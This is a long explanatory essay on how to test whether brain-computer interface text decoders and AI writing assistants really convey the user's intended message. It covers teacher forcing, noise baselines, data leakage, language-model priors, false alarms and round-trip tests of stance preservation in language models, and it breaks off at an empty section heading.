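### How the later implant study checked its answers

Birbaumer and Chaudhary later worked with a German man who had ALS and was losing control of his eyes. In March 2019 surgeons implanted two 64-electrode grids in the areas of his brain that control movement. In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (2022), Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues describe how software turned the firing rate of a few neurons into the pitch of a tone. The man learned to raise the pitch for "yes" and lower it for "no". A synthetic voice then read out groups of letters, followed by single letters, and he accepted or rejected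 each.

Before spelling, the patient had to match target tones, which the software played in a scrambled order of high and low. This is a message-passing test with only two possible messages. In the rounds just before spelling sessions, he matched 86.6% of 5,700 tones. The researchers usually let him go on to spell only after he had matched 80%, so these rounds include more successes than a random sample would. But he reached 80% more than 200 times in the study's 1,176 feedback sessions, whereas random guessing would reach it about seven times, or about once in every 170 rounds of 20 tones.

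Hearing a high tone might have changed the man's neural firing without his intending it, and the researchers acknowledge that sounds may have activated areas near the electrodes. But such a reflex could not easily spell a name, and on his first three days with the speller he correctly copied his own name, his wife's and his son's. After that, the researchers mostly relied on tone matching before letting him spell freely.

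He produced intelligible text on 44 of the 107 days on which he tried, at about one character a minute. Three of the paper's authors judged what was intelligible, and his family or an experimenter interpreted misspelled words, which leaves some room for wishful reading. The researchers could have reduced this risk by asking outsiders to rate his output mixed with strings from a decoder running on shuffled signals. But many of the messages were specific, such as a request to play an album by the band Tool loudly, and would be very unlikely to come from random letter choices. This is much better evidence than the 2017 study provided, though it comes from only one patient.

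### How teacher forcing gives away the answer

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG needs no surgery, so a working EEG-to-text decoder could help many people who cannot have or do not want a speech implant. Much of the research uses ZuCo, a dataset of EEG recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. The decoder's task is to reproduce each sentence from its recording.

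Many of the impressive scores in this field depended on teacher forcing. Suppose the correct sentence is "She poured him a cup of tea". At each step, the tester gives the decoder all the correct words so far and asks only for the next one:

| Correct words supplied | Decoder's next word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She poured him a | glass | Wrong (cup) |
| She poured him a cup | of | Right |
| She poured him a cup of | tea | Right |

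Anyone who knows English could do this without a brain recording. The mistake at "glass" also doesn't affect later predictions, because the tester replaces it with "cup" before the next step. A decoder working alone would have to continue from "glass" and might well end with "wine".

If E is the recording and w₁, w₂ and so on are the correct words, the decoder under teacher forcing estimates

P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, E).

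In real use, the mediator has only its own earlier guesses in place of w₁ to wₜ₋₁. Teacher forcing is a standard and useful way to train a language model, but using it during testing gives the mediator most of the principal's message, so a high score is weak evidence of what the decoder got from her brain.

Some other tests also depend on having the correct answer, though less obviously. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* (2025) describes an earlier method that matched brain recordings with segments of speech. The method ranked the correct segment in its top ten 70% of the time, but it needed that segment during the test. No such segment would exist for a paralysed person who wanted to say something new.

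### Replacing the EEG with noise

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, trained the same decoders on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both. They scored the output with BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of the decoder's words that also appear in the correct sentence. These are the results for two of the language models they used, BART and T5, on one combination of ZuCo's reading tasks:

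| Training input | Test input | BART, teacher forcing | BART, no teacher forcing | T5, no teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 | 16.6 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

The first two rows show that BART, after training on EEG, did no worse when tested without it. The last row shows that BART did slightly better when it never received a brain recording than when it received real EEG throughout. Teacher forcing nearly tripled its score regardless of the input.

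T5 may have extracted some information from the EEG, since it scored about one point higher when trained and tested on EEG than when trained and tested on noise. On another combination of reading tasks, the gap was half a point. Jo and colleagues gave no margin of error for these scores, so the difference could be due to chance.

One test sentence came from a lukewarm film review. Under teacher forcing, the EEG and noise versions of BART produced the same garbled string, with "good", "but" and "one" in the right places. Without teacher forcing, the EEG version wrote that a man had won a seat in the US House of Representatives in 1946, and the noise version described a man's degree in political science. Both had defaulted to the kind of biography common on Wikipedia. Such sentences still score above zero on BLEU-1, because words like "the" and "a" appear in almost any text.

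The team's later journal article, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), reports that many EEG-to-text models do at least as well on noise as on EEG. According to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), Jo and colleagues recommend testing without teacher forcing and claiming success only when a decoder significantly outperforms noise. They also recommend reporting confidence intervals and the size of the difference.

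Random numbers are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because real EEG differs from them in many ways unrelated to words. For example, a decoder might detect that a reader is getting tired and guess that the sentence came late in the session. A stricter control pairs real recordings with the wrong text. *Brain-to-text*, a study that used electrodes on the surface of the brain, did this by shifting the training recordings by half their length while leaving the labels in place. The comparison decoder therefore trained on realistic brain activity and the same words, but the two no longer matched.

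### EEG-to-text without teacher forcing

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, accept most of this criticism. They compared EEG with noise on ZuCo for eight models and found no statistically detectable difference. But they argue that this is partly due to the dataset. A person's EEG changes from hour to hour and day to day, and ZuCo's participants did not reread the same sentences in different sessions, so a decoder could not learn which parts of the signal stay the same.

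They therefore recorded two people over eight days. Each participant read a Chinese sentence word by word and then silently recalled it, as if about to say it. The participants did this four times for each of 1,124 sentences and 16 times for each of another 252.

The researchers also gave the decoders an easier task. Each decoder turned the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, instead of producing text. The score was the correlation between this embedding and that of the correct sentence, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best model scored about 0.17 with EEG, compared with 0.07 for noise. Zhang and colleagues concluded that EEG contains some decodable information about language and that decoding without teacher forcing is feasible. They have not yet shown that a person could write a sentence this way.

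The noise baseline looks doubtful, however. Each of the eight models has the same listed noise score for the new dataset as for ZuCo, to two decimal places, although the new sentences are Chinese and ZuCo's are English. Separate tests are unlikely to match so closely, so the researchers may have reused the ZuCo scores. A decoder trained on noise and the new sentences could learn what a typical sentence looks like and might score better than 0.07. Shuffling the sentences within each recording session would give a fairer baseline.

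The team's direct comparison of recordings does not depend on that baseline, but the effect was small. On one measure of similarity, two recordings of the same person on different days scored 18.3 when the sentence was the same and 17.7 when it was different. Recordings made close together scored above 21 in both cases, so the time of the recording affected the EEG much more than the sentence did.

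The decoder may also have been recognising familiar sentences rather than decoding new ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested how performance grows with more data, they used new recordings of sentences already in the training set. Adding recordings of other sentences did not help. They estimate that, if improvement stayed linear, about 700 repetitions of each sentence might bring the match close to that between translations of a sentence in two languages, but a person with something new to say could not provide those repetitions beforehand.

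### Test material in the training data

Data leakage occurs when material from the test also appears in the training data. This can easily happen by accident in brain research, because many participants usually hear or read the same text. A researcher who divides the recordings at random may train the decoder on one participant's brain recording for a passage and test it on another participant's recording for the same passage.

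Yin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, measured how much having the same stories in the training and test data can raise a decoder's scores. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which track blood flow in the brain, from people listening to stories. A decoder called UniCoRN reached a BLEU-1 score of about 26 when the test stories were absent from its training data. When they divided the scans at random, which put the same stories in both sets, one version reached 73.

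The effect of more training also depended on how the researchers divided the data. When they divided it by listener, so that every test story had already appeared in the training data, going from 20 to 30 rounds of training raised the score from 50 to 55. When the test stories were new, the score stayed at 25.91. This is what one would expect if the decoder was memorising stories.

A noise control might not reveal that a decoder has memorised the test passages. The decoder might use a real scan only to identify which memorised passage the person was hearing, and it would still score much better than it would on noise. Researchers therefore need to keep the test text out of the training data as well as compare the decoder with noise.

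Pictures reconstructed from brain scans can mislead in a similar way. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues examined methods that pass decoded features to an image generator. The pictures looked convincing on a popular dataset whose training and test images had similar subjects, but the methods did worse on a dataset whose training and test images came from different categories. The researchers argue that such a system may mostly assign the scan to a category from its training data, and the generator then invents a realistic example. A viewer who sees a detailed picture of an aeroplane may assume the details came from the brain, when the scan may have supplied only the category.

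Testers can limit this confusion by scoring the brain signal before a generator adds anything. *Brain-CLIPLM*, a recent EEG-to-text design, uses EEG to choose keywords and then has a language model write a sentence around them. A tester can compare these keywords with those produced from noise or mismatched recordings, and treat the rest of the sentence as the language model's work.

### Signals that nobody meant to send

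If a decoder has no access to the answers and does clearly better with the matching brain recordings than with noise or mismatched recordings, the brain signal must have contributed something to its output. The person may still not have been trying to say what the decoder produced. ZuCo's participants were reading other people's sentences, so a perfect decoder would have produced film reviews they might have disagreed with.

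The 2017 blood-flow study used statements that people would react to automatically, because the researchers suspected that completely locked-in patients lose the ability to control their brain activity deliberately. But somebody can recognise that "Berlin is the capital of France" is false without intending to tell anyone. A patient's automatic reaction to a question about whether life is worth living might also differ from the answer they would give after thinking about it.

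Researchers could test for intention by asking the patient, on randomly chosen trials, to give the wrong answer or no answer. If the decoded answer followed the instruction, the patient would be controlling it. If it still matched the truth of the statement, the decoder would be detecting recognition instead.

The man with the implant had more control than this, because he decided what to spell and could delete a letter he didn't want. 295 days after the operation, he used the speller to ask for a way to save, edit and delete whole phrases.

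## Separating the brain signal from the language model in speech decoders

The locked-in man's speller produced about one character a minute. Newer speech implants let some people attempt whole sentences and communicate at nearly 60 words a minute. These implants rely partly on a language model, a program that estimates how likely each word is given the words before it. Because the language model corrects many errors, the accuracy of the text does not show how much of the text came from the user's brain.

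### From electrodes to sentences

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. He cannot speak intelligibly, but neurons in that area still fire in distinctive patterns when he tries.

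Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns this activity into probabilities for silence and for the 39 phonemes of American English, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. If he tries to say "pat", the network may give "p" and "b" almost equal probabilities, because the lips move in nearly the same way for both. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for a sequence that fits the sounds and is plausible English. Words appear on a screen as he tries to speak. When he stops, the software reprocesses the whole utterance and a large language model rescores the best candidates. With the newest decoder, this typically takes just under two seconds.

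### How a likely word beats the right one

The software combines the two kinds of evidence by multiplying them:

score(word) = P(signal | word) × P(word | context).

The first factor, the signal likelihood, is how probable this brain activity would be if the user were attempting that word. The second, the language prior, is how probable the word was before the software processed the activity.

Suppose a man tries to say "Where is my kilt?" and the decoder has to choose between "kilt" and "quilt":

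| Word | Signal likelihood | Language prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| kilt | 0.06 | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| quilt | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.000008 |

The brain signal favours "kilt" by three to one, but the language model favours "quilt" by eight to one, so the screen shows "quilt". If these are the only candidates, the decoder gives "quilt" a probability of 73%.

This is a reasonable guess for an average English speaker but a bad one for a man who wears a kilt every weekend. A language model adapted to his own sentences would make the mistake less often. Engineers can also adjust how much weight the decoder gives the language model. In *iPhoneme* (2026), a decoder for people with ALS, the best settings weighted the brain signal and the language model equally. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), the best weight for the language model fell as the researchers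 made the signal clearer by combining more recordings of each word.

Huang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems*, sorted the errors of brain-to-text and speech-recognition systems by how common the intended word was. Every model did substantially worse on infrequent words, and errors on those words also changed the meaning more. The language model's prior would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of training examples, because rare words seldom appear in the brain recordings used to train a neural network. Researchers could separate the two explanations by decoding the same recordings with and without the language model. If the prior is the cause, the gap between common and rare words should be wider with the language model.

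### Counting the bits

Picking one word from 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). If the context narrows the candidates to eight equally likely words, the brain signal needs to supply only 3 bits (log₂ 8). The decoder could then get every word right from a signal far too weak to pick out one word from 1,000.

More generally, a word needs

−log₂ P(word | context)

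bits from the signal. In the example above, "quilt" needs about 11 bits and "kilt" about 14. Correct but unpredictable words are therefore the best evidence that a decoder is reading the brain, and researchers could report accuracy separately for words that the language model considered unlikely.

The context a language model uses to predict each word consists largely of the user's earlier words, which the decoder also had to get from the brain. So if context supplies seven of the ten bits needed for each word, it doesn't follow that the language model wrote seven-tenths of the sentence. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) makes this point about its own decoder, which receives no text. At the remaining three bits per word, the brain signal must supply 30 bits for a ten-word sentence, enough to pick one sentence out of about a billion. The calculation changes if the context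 comes from another source, such as a microphone that picks up what the other person has just asked.

A short list of permitted words also acts as a prior. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) tested a woman with ALS who had electrodes in her speech motor cortex. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, her decoder got 9.1% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. If all words are equally likely, identifying one takes 5.6 bits with the smaller vocabulary and 16.9 bits with the larger. The smaller vocabulary makes decoding easier but prevents the user from saying anything that isn't on the list.

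### Accuracy before the language model

Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words someone would have to change, insert or delete to correct the decoded text, divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this rate reflects both the neural decoder and the language model. The phoneme error rate applies the same calculation to speech sounds, and researchers can measure it before the language model affects the output.

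In Willett's study, 19.7% of phonemes were wrong at that stage. If phoneme errors were independent, a four-phoneme word would be entirely correct only 42% of the time. The full system got about 76% of words right.

Later work with the same woman's recordings suggests that word accuracy can improve considerably without a better signal. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (2024) describes a public competition to decode these recordings. The organisers' decoder had a word error rate of 9.7%, less than half of Willett's 23.8%, although its phoneme error rate was slightly worse, at 21.2%. Willett's system ran live and the competition used stored recordings, so the language model may not account for all of the improvement. But *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) notes that much of the improvement on this benchmark came from language modelling rather than better extraction of the neural signal. *A cross-species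 neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes a later entry that used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to choose the final sentence from the outputs of ten versions of a decoder trained on the woman's recordings.

*End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) decodes letters directly from the recordings of the man in Card's study, without an external language model. Its decoder got 23.8% of characters wrong, compared with 30% for a baseline decoder. It decoded some sentences perfectly. In others it made errors that any reader can repair, such as "I like to enjoe my live in the cuntrry" for "I like to enjoy my life in the country". But it decoded "Some new types of furniture" as "Thon ne lases are pier".

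These failures are easy to recognise, but a language model might turn the same signal into a fluent sentence about something else, and a listener would have no reason to question it.

Khanday's error rate rose from about 10% in early sessions to 40–45% in later ones. The researchers' explanation, a fading signal, is doubtful because Card's team found that the man's neural activity stayed fairly stable over the same period and that he could still copy sentences with very high accuracy. He had switched to mouthing words silently, which is harder to decode, and *iPhoneme* reports that his later test sentences contained brand names and words like "barometric".

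The effect of a language model is clearest when researchers keep the recordings and the neural decoder the same and change only the language model. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, made this comparison for the woman in Willett's study and the man in Card's. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports a similar comparison for Mandarin. The last row, on a 2021 system for a man who had lost his speech after a stroke, combines figures from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* and *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*.

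| System | Errors without external language model | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feng, man's recordings | 5.2% of words | 1.6% |
| Feng, woman's recordings | 12.6% of words | 6.2% |
| Mandarin | 38.5% of characters | 26.9% |
| 50-word system, 2021 | about 60% of words | 25.6% |

On the man's recordings, Feng's decoder was about 95% accurate before the external language model had any effect, so the brain signal must carry much of the message. But even without the external language model, the decoder had some knowledge of English, because it includes part of Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on a large amount of transcribed speech. Even Khanday's network could have learned common spellings from its 8,072 training sentences. The scores in the middle column are therefore upper limits on what the signal achieved alone.

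Feng and colleagues also decoded the man's validation sentences with different language models. With no external model, 6.8% of words were wrong. A model they describe as mismatched reduced this only to 6.2%, while their preferred model reduced it to 2.6%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how closely the English a model was trained on resembles the test sentences, and that English may not include a user's private jokes or friends' surnames.

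They also report that weaker neural decoders gain more from a language model. This is true in percentage points, but not always in proportion. The language model removed 62% of the best decoder's errors and only half of the weakest decoder's.

### Running the language model alone

Researchers can also do the reverse and test how well the language model does without the brain signal. *Translating neural signals to text using a Brain-Machine Interface* (2019) set its chance level by drawing words at random according to the language model's probabilities. This is fairer than treating all words as equally likely, but still too lenient, because a decoder that has learned nothing from the brain can always choose the most likely word. If one word has a 60% chance and ten others have 4% each, random draws will be right about 38% of the time, while always choosing the most likely word will be right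 60% of the time.

*Removing Timing Shortcuts* used a stronger baseline. With recordings made from outside the skull and five responses to each word combined, the neural decoder got 74.3% of words wrong, and the language model alone got 73.8% wrong. Together they did better than either alone, and the improvement depended on using the matching brain response. Combining two sources with similar error rates can reduce errors if they get different words wrong.

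The same study found that when the neural decoder processed all the words of a sentence jointly, adding a language model gave results close to, or worse than, those of the language model alone. A decoder that sees a whole sentence can learn sentence patterns, which a language model already has, instead of the brain's response to each word. The decoder's score alone would not have revealed this problem.

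### Copying a sentence and having a conversation

Most of these figures come from copying tasks, in which a sentence appears on a screen and the user tries to say it. This is a message-passing test, since the user sees the sentence and the decoder does not. It's a good test of whether the implant works, but the user doesn't choose the words.

In Card's study, word accuracy reached 99.2% when the man was copying text. In free use, he produced 183,060 sentences, averaging just under 11 words each. He rated 53.3% of them completely correct as decoded and another 26.1% mostly correct, and he corrected 12.9% himself. The remaining 8% or so were wrong.

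If each word had an independent 99.2% chance of being right, about 92% of 11-word sentences would be perfect. Part of the gap between 92% and 53% arises because he reached 99.2% with a decoder that he used only in the last months of the study, and in everyday life he came to prefer silent speech, which averaged 96.5% in copying tests. At that rate, about 68% of sentences would be perfect, still well above 53%. Card and colleagues found that fatigue, topic and utterance length all affected his ratings, and he often ran several sentences together. The language model may also predict test sentences better than it predicts what he says to his family.

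Only the man knows what he meant to say in those conversations, so the researchers had no way to check his ratings. They told him to be strict and to count "cat" for "cats" as an error. He reported pressing the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time.

A test between copying and conversation would help, such as asking him to describe a picture or short film in his own words. The experimenter would know roughly what a correct description should contain, but the language model would not have that information.

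### How users confirm and correct the text

The man in Card's study rates and corrects sentences mainly by looking at on-screen buttons. An eye tracker detects his gaze, so his approval does not pass through the speech decoder. He can also have the sentence read aloud in a synthetic version of his old voice, or spell a word letter by letter.

Confirming text this way takes effort. In the sentences the participant chose to correct, he changed about one word in eight. He marked many others "mostly correct" and left them unchanged, including one about somebody "creating a video game for killer whales". Some of the sentences he rated incorrect were grammatical, and a reader might have believed he meant them.

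His approval also affects later output, because the researchers train the decoder on sentences he has confirmed. If he approves a slightly wrong sentence, the decoder learns to associate that brain activity with words he did not intend. Writers often approve drafts that differ slightly from what they meant, so this training could reinforce small errors. However, Card's team found that accuracy generally improved over time.

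### Output when the user says nothing

A speech decoder can be tested while the user is not trying to speak, because any text it produces then must be false. In *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test with two people paralysed by strokes. Some of the brain areas active when the participants tried to speak also responded when they read or listened to a podcast.

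A detector trained only on attempts to speak raised a false alarm as often as every 27 seconds for one participant and every three minutes for the other. After each false alarm, the rest of the system would have chosen one of its ten words, because it had to output something. The researchers also trained the detector on examples of reading and listening, and added a second program to check each detection. The full system produced no false output in 63 minutes of reading and listening, although a laugh triggered it once at another time.

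Sixty-three minutes is a short test for a device that someone may wear all day. Although there were no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one every 21 minutes (at 95% confidence). Card's participant used his system for an average of 9.5 hours a day once he could do so without researchers present. At that rate of false alarms, he would see about 27 false messages a day.

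The two participants disagreed about how much this matters. One always preferred a system that waited a second or two to avoid false output. The other wanted that for formal occasions such as a work presentation, but would accept some false output in casual conversation if the system was faster.

Inner speech is harder to exclude. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* that decoders trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance. They then asked two participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial.

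An ordinary language model could have produced that result by itself, because "three" often follows "two". The researchers therefore used one that contained only numbers and ignored their order. It could not favour a rising sequence, so any rise had to come from the brain activity. As a further check, they ran the same analysis on imagined sentences that did not involve counting, and found no rise.

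When participants thought freely about prompts such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder's output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues decided not to publish the phrases because they could not tell whether these reflected the participants' thoughts. This was sensible, since a language model can produce plausible phrases from noise.

The researchers also tested two safeguards. Training a decoder to treat inner speech as silence largely stopped it from decoding imagined sentences in recorded data. For people who want to use inner speech deliberately, the system can wait for an imagined password before decoding. In a live test with one woman, it correctly detected whether she had imagined the password 98.75% of the time.

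### Decoding the gist

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, tried to recover the meaning of a story instead of its sounds. Three people each listened to about 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers used each person's scans to build a model that predicts how that person's brain will respond to a given piece of text. When the person hears a new story, a language model proposes continuations of the text decoded so far, the brain model predicts the response to each, and the software keeps those whose predicted responses best match the scan.

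The language model generates every candidate, and the decoder uses the brain scan only to choose among them. When a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The topic is close, but the output changes the first person to the third and adds that she hasn't started learning to drive.

As a chance baseline, the researchers had the language model generate text without brain data. The decoder's word error rate was 92% to 94%, barely better than the baseline's rate of about 96%. It did much better on a measure of meaning, beating chance at 72% to 82% of points in the stories. The comparison shows that the scans contributed something but not which details came from them, so a listener could not safely rely on any particular phrase.

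A more recent system, presented in *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025), generated descriptions of short videos from the brain activity of people watching them. The descriptions identified the right video from 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. That baseline is sound because the language model alone would not favour the correct video. But picking one video from 100 takes fewer than seven bits of information, so a description can do that while getting many details wrong.

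Meaning scores can also mislead because modern language models represent each word by numbers that partly reflect the words before it. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* warns that a decoder trained to predict these numbers can score well while extracting little about individual words, and that clues about a word's position in the text can inflate the score too. It recommends reporting the contributions of single words and context separately.

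Gist decoders may matter most for people whose speech motor cortex is damaged, because the implants described above need signals from that area. Sankaran and Chiong warn that a decoder of meaning might also produce text while its user watches a film or thinks privately. The user would then need a separate way to signal which output was meant as a message.

### Choosing a chatbot's reply

*This patient's Neuralink brain implant gets a boost from generative AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes Brad Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak. He moves a computer cursor with his Neuralink implant, which does not decode speech. Typing this way is slow, so he began using an app that listens to the conversation and has the chatbot Grok suggest replies. He selects one, and a clone of his former voice reads it out. When a friend wanted a gift idea for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose Grok's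 suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

Even if the implant decoded the user's click perfectly, choosing one of four replies offered by an app conveys at most two bits, however long the reply is. A speech implant's user has to attempt each word, which the language model then helps to identify. In the app, a chatbot composes the replies, and much of the information in them comes from the other person's question.

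Smith can still reject all the suggestions and type something else, so he has more control than the two bits imply. He also seemed delighted with the carrots. People without disabilities also choose suggested replies on their phones to save time, and Smith saves far more than they do. The friend can reasonably conclude that Smith liked the idea, but not that he thought of it.

Testing the cursor decoder cannot measure this influence. A tester would have to run the app on the same conversation without Smith and see whether his replies differ from the chatbot's top suggestions. A record of what he wanted to say before the suggestions appeared would also help.

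### Whether a language model takes control away

van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, distinguish two kinds of control. Executory control is mainly control over whether something is said. A user has it if the system stays quiet until she wants to speak. Guidance control is control over how she puts it, including the ability to change course halfway through a sentence. Silva's participants had good executory control, but with a vocabulary of ten words they had very little guidance control.

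Some ethicists worry that predictive language models take over part of the user's role in guiding what is said. People often start speaking before they have decided what to say, and a model that fills the gaps may determine it for them. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that a user might accept output that is close to what she meant and come to believe it was exactly what she meant. Other people may also hold her responsible for words the model supplied. In *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, He, Siok and Wang (2026) describe this as the problem of attributing "who said what".

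The opposing argument is that language models increase users' agency by letting them communicate faster and with fewer mistakes. In *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024) think there is a strong case for this. Without a language model, the man in Card's study would have had complete control over his device, but it might have produced "Thon ne lases are pier" when he meant to talk about furniture.

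This argument is convincing for most sentences with today's best implants. But a language model can raise average accuracy while making certain words harder to say, as it did with the kilt. It helps people most when they say what others usually say. Those who need an unusual word, or want to express an unusual opinion, may lose some control.

Designers can reduce that drawback. Freudenburg and colleagues mention letting users review text before anyone else sees it and choose between formal and informal language models. In a study that van Stuijvenberg's team reviewed, potential users wanted models that sounded like them, although some feared that a personalised model might reveal too much. The screen could also mark words where the brain signal and the language model disagreed, so the user knows which words to check.

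The right balance also depends on what is at stake. A wrong word is tolerable in a joke among friends but not in a decision about life-sustaining treatment. For such a decision, the software could assign "continue" and "stop" equal prior probabilities, so that the choice between them depends only on the brain signal. The doctor could then ask again on a different day with the options reversed, and have the patient confirm the answer with her eyes if she can still move them.

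## Comparing meaning before and after AI writing and summarising

Someone testing an AI writing assistant can choose the message in advance, but it is harder to judge whether the paragraph the assistant writes means the same thing. In a round-trip test, the assistant puts a known message into words, a person or program works out the message from those words alone, and the tester compares the result with the original.

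Translation has long had a version of this test. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, has a model translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and then, in a separate request with no context, back into English. The tester only needs to compare English with English, but if a sentence comes back wrong, the result doesn't show which translation introduced the error.

### From a position to an argument and back

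Liu and colleagues ran a round-trip test on opinions with nine language models. They used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". They gave a model a proposition and a position, and it wrote an argument of up to 100 words. In a separate call, the same model received only the proposition and the argument, and chose the position that the argument seemed to take. They repeated this 100 times for each position on each proposition, so each model wrote about 56,000 arguments.

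The results for each proposition form a 5×5 grid called a transition matrix. The rows are the starting positions, the columns are the positions the second call chose, and each entry is

Tᵢⱼ = P(read back as j | started as i).

A perfect channel would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The stance preservation rate is the average of the five diagonal entries, averaged over all propositions. Since each position is the starting point equally often, a reader that ignored the argument would score exactly 0.2, whatever it guessed. A strong prior therefore does not raise a mediator's score.

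These are the averages for GPT-5.4, the newest of the nine models:

| Starting position | Same position | Same side, different strength | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% reversed |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 7.6% reversed |
| Neutral | 70.3% | – | 29.7% took a side |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.1% reversed |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% reversed |

If GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 arguments for "agree", it would classify about 777 as "agree strongly", 147 as "agree", none as neutral and 76 as some form of disagreement. Its preservation rate is the average of the second column, 0.593. With the standard prompts, preservation rates ranged from 0.438 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.686 for GPT-4.1.

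### How much the losses matter

GPT-5.4 failed to return the original position 40.7% of the time, but most of these failures were mild. In 32.8% of all cases, the position stayed on the same side but became stronger. Neutral positions became opinions in 5.9% of cases, and positions reversed in only 1.8%. GPT-5.4 therefore preserved whether a message was for, against or neutral about 92% of the time. Some weaker models did much worse, with GPT-3.5-turbo reversing 18% of positions.

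Exaggeration does more damage when someone adds up many messages. Suppose 50 residents mildly support a fuel tax and 50 mildly oppose it. If GPT-5.4 both writes and reads their submissions with its average error rates, at least 82 of the 100 would appear to hold strong views.

The prompt may have caused some of this exaggeration. Liu and colleagues told the writing model not to mention the option or its label, so it could not write "I agree, but not strongly". A short argument that gives only reasons in favour tends to sound like strong support. A real sender could state how strongly she feels, so 0.593 is not an estimate of how often everyday messages go wrong. But if mild and strong arguments were just hard to tell apart, strong positions should often have come back as mild ones. This almost never happened with GPT-5.4, and strengthening was more common than weakening for all nine models.

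The researchers also tried to fix the problem by shuffling the options and giving GPT-4o-mini worked examples, but this hardly changed its score. They then asked GPT-5.4 to check each argument against the assigned position, and each reading against the argument, as an impartial third party would. This raised its overall score from 0.593 to 0.637, but the higher score hid an increase in the share of "agree" positions that came back reversed, from 7.6% to 25.2%.

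With the same checks and more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 0.775, and reversals of "agree" fell to 1%. Nearly all of the gain came from conveying the strength of positions more accurately. Neutral positions stayed neutral 60.7% of the time, down from 70.3%, so the share of messages that kept their original stance (for, against or neutral) was 91%, slightly lower than with the standard prompts.

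### Comparing the model with human readers

To find out whether the writing or the reading was at fault, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments without AI help. All the arguments were about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", with 20 for each position. They treated the readers' most common answer as what each argument conveyed.

The error for "agree" came from the writing. The readers thought all 20 of those arguments opposed abandoning AI, and one opens by saying that AI should not be abandoned. For "disagree", people labelled all 20 arguments correctly but GPT-5.4 read every one as "disagree strongly", so the error came from the model's reading. A human recipient would have understood those arguments, so the round-trip score overstates the loss for messages that a person will read.

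Individual readers agreed with the group's most common answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favours the readers, because each reader's own answer helped to decide the group's. It also covers only one unusual proposition, since GPT-5.4 reversed "agree" in just 7.6% of cases across all 112 propositions.

Using the same model to write and read the text can also hide errors. Liu and colleagues noticed that models handled negatives badly and often reversed propositions with words like "ban". If a model reversed the same proposition once while writing and again while reading, the two errors would cancel out, and the test would give a perfect score to text that argued for the wrong side. A model might also use a phrase like "worth considering" to express strong support and interpret it that way when reading its own text, although people would not.

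### Whether a different model is an independent judge

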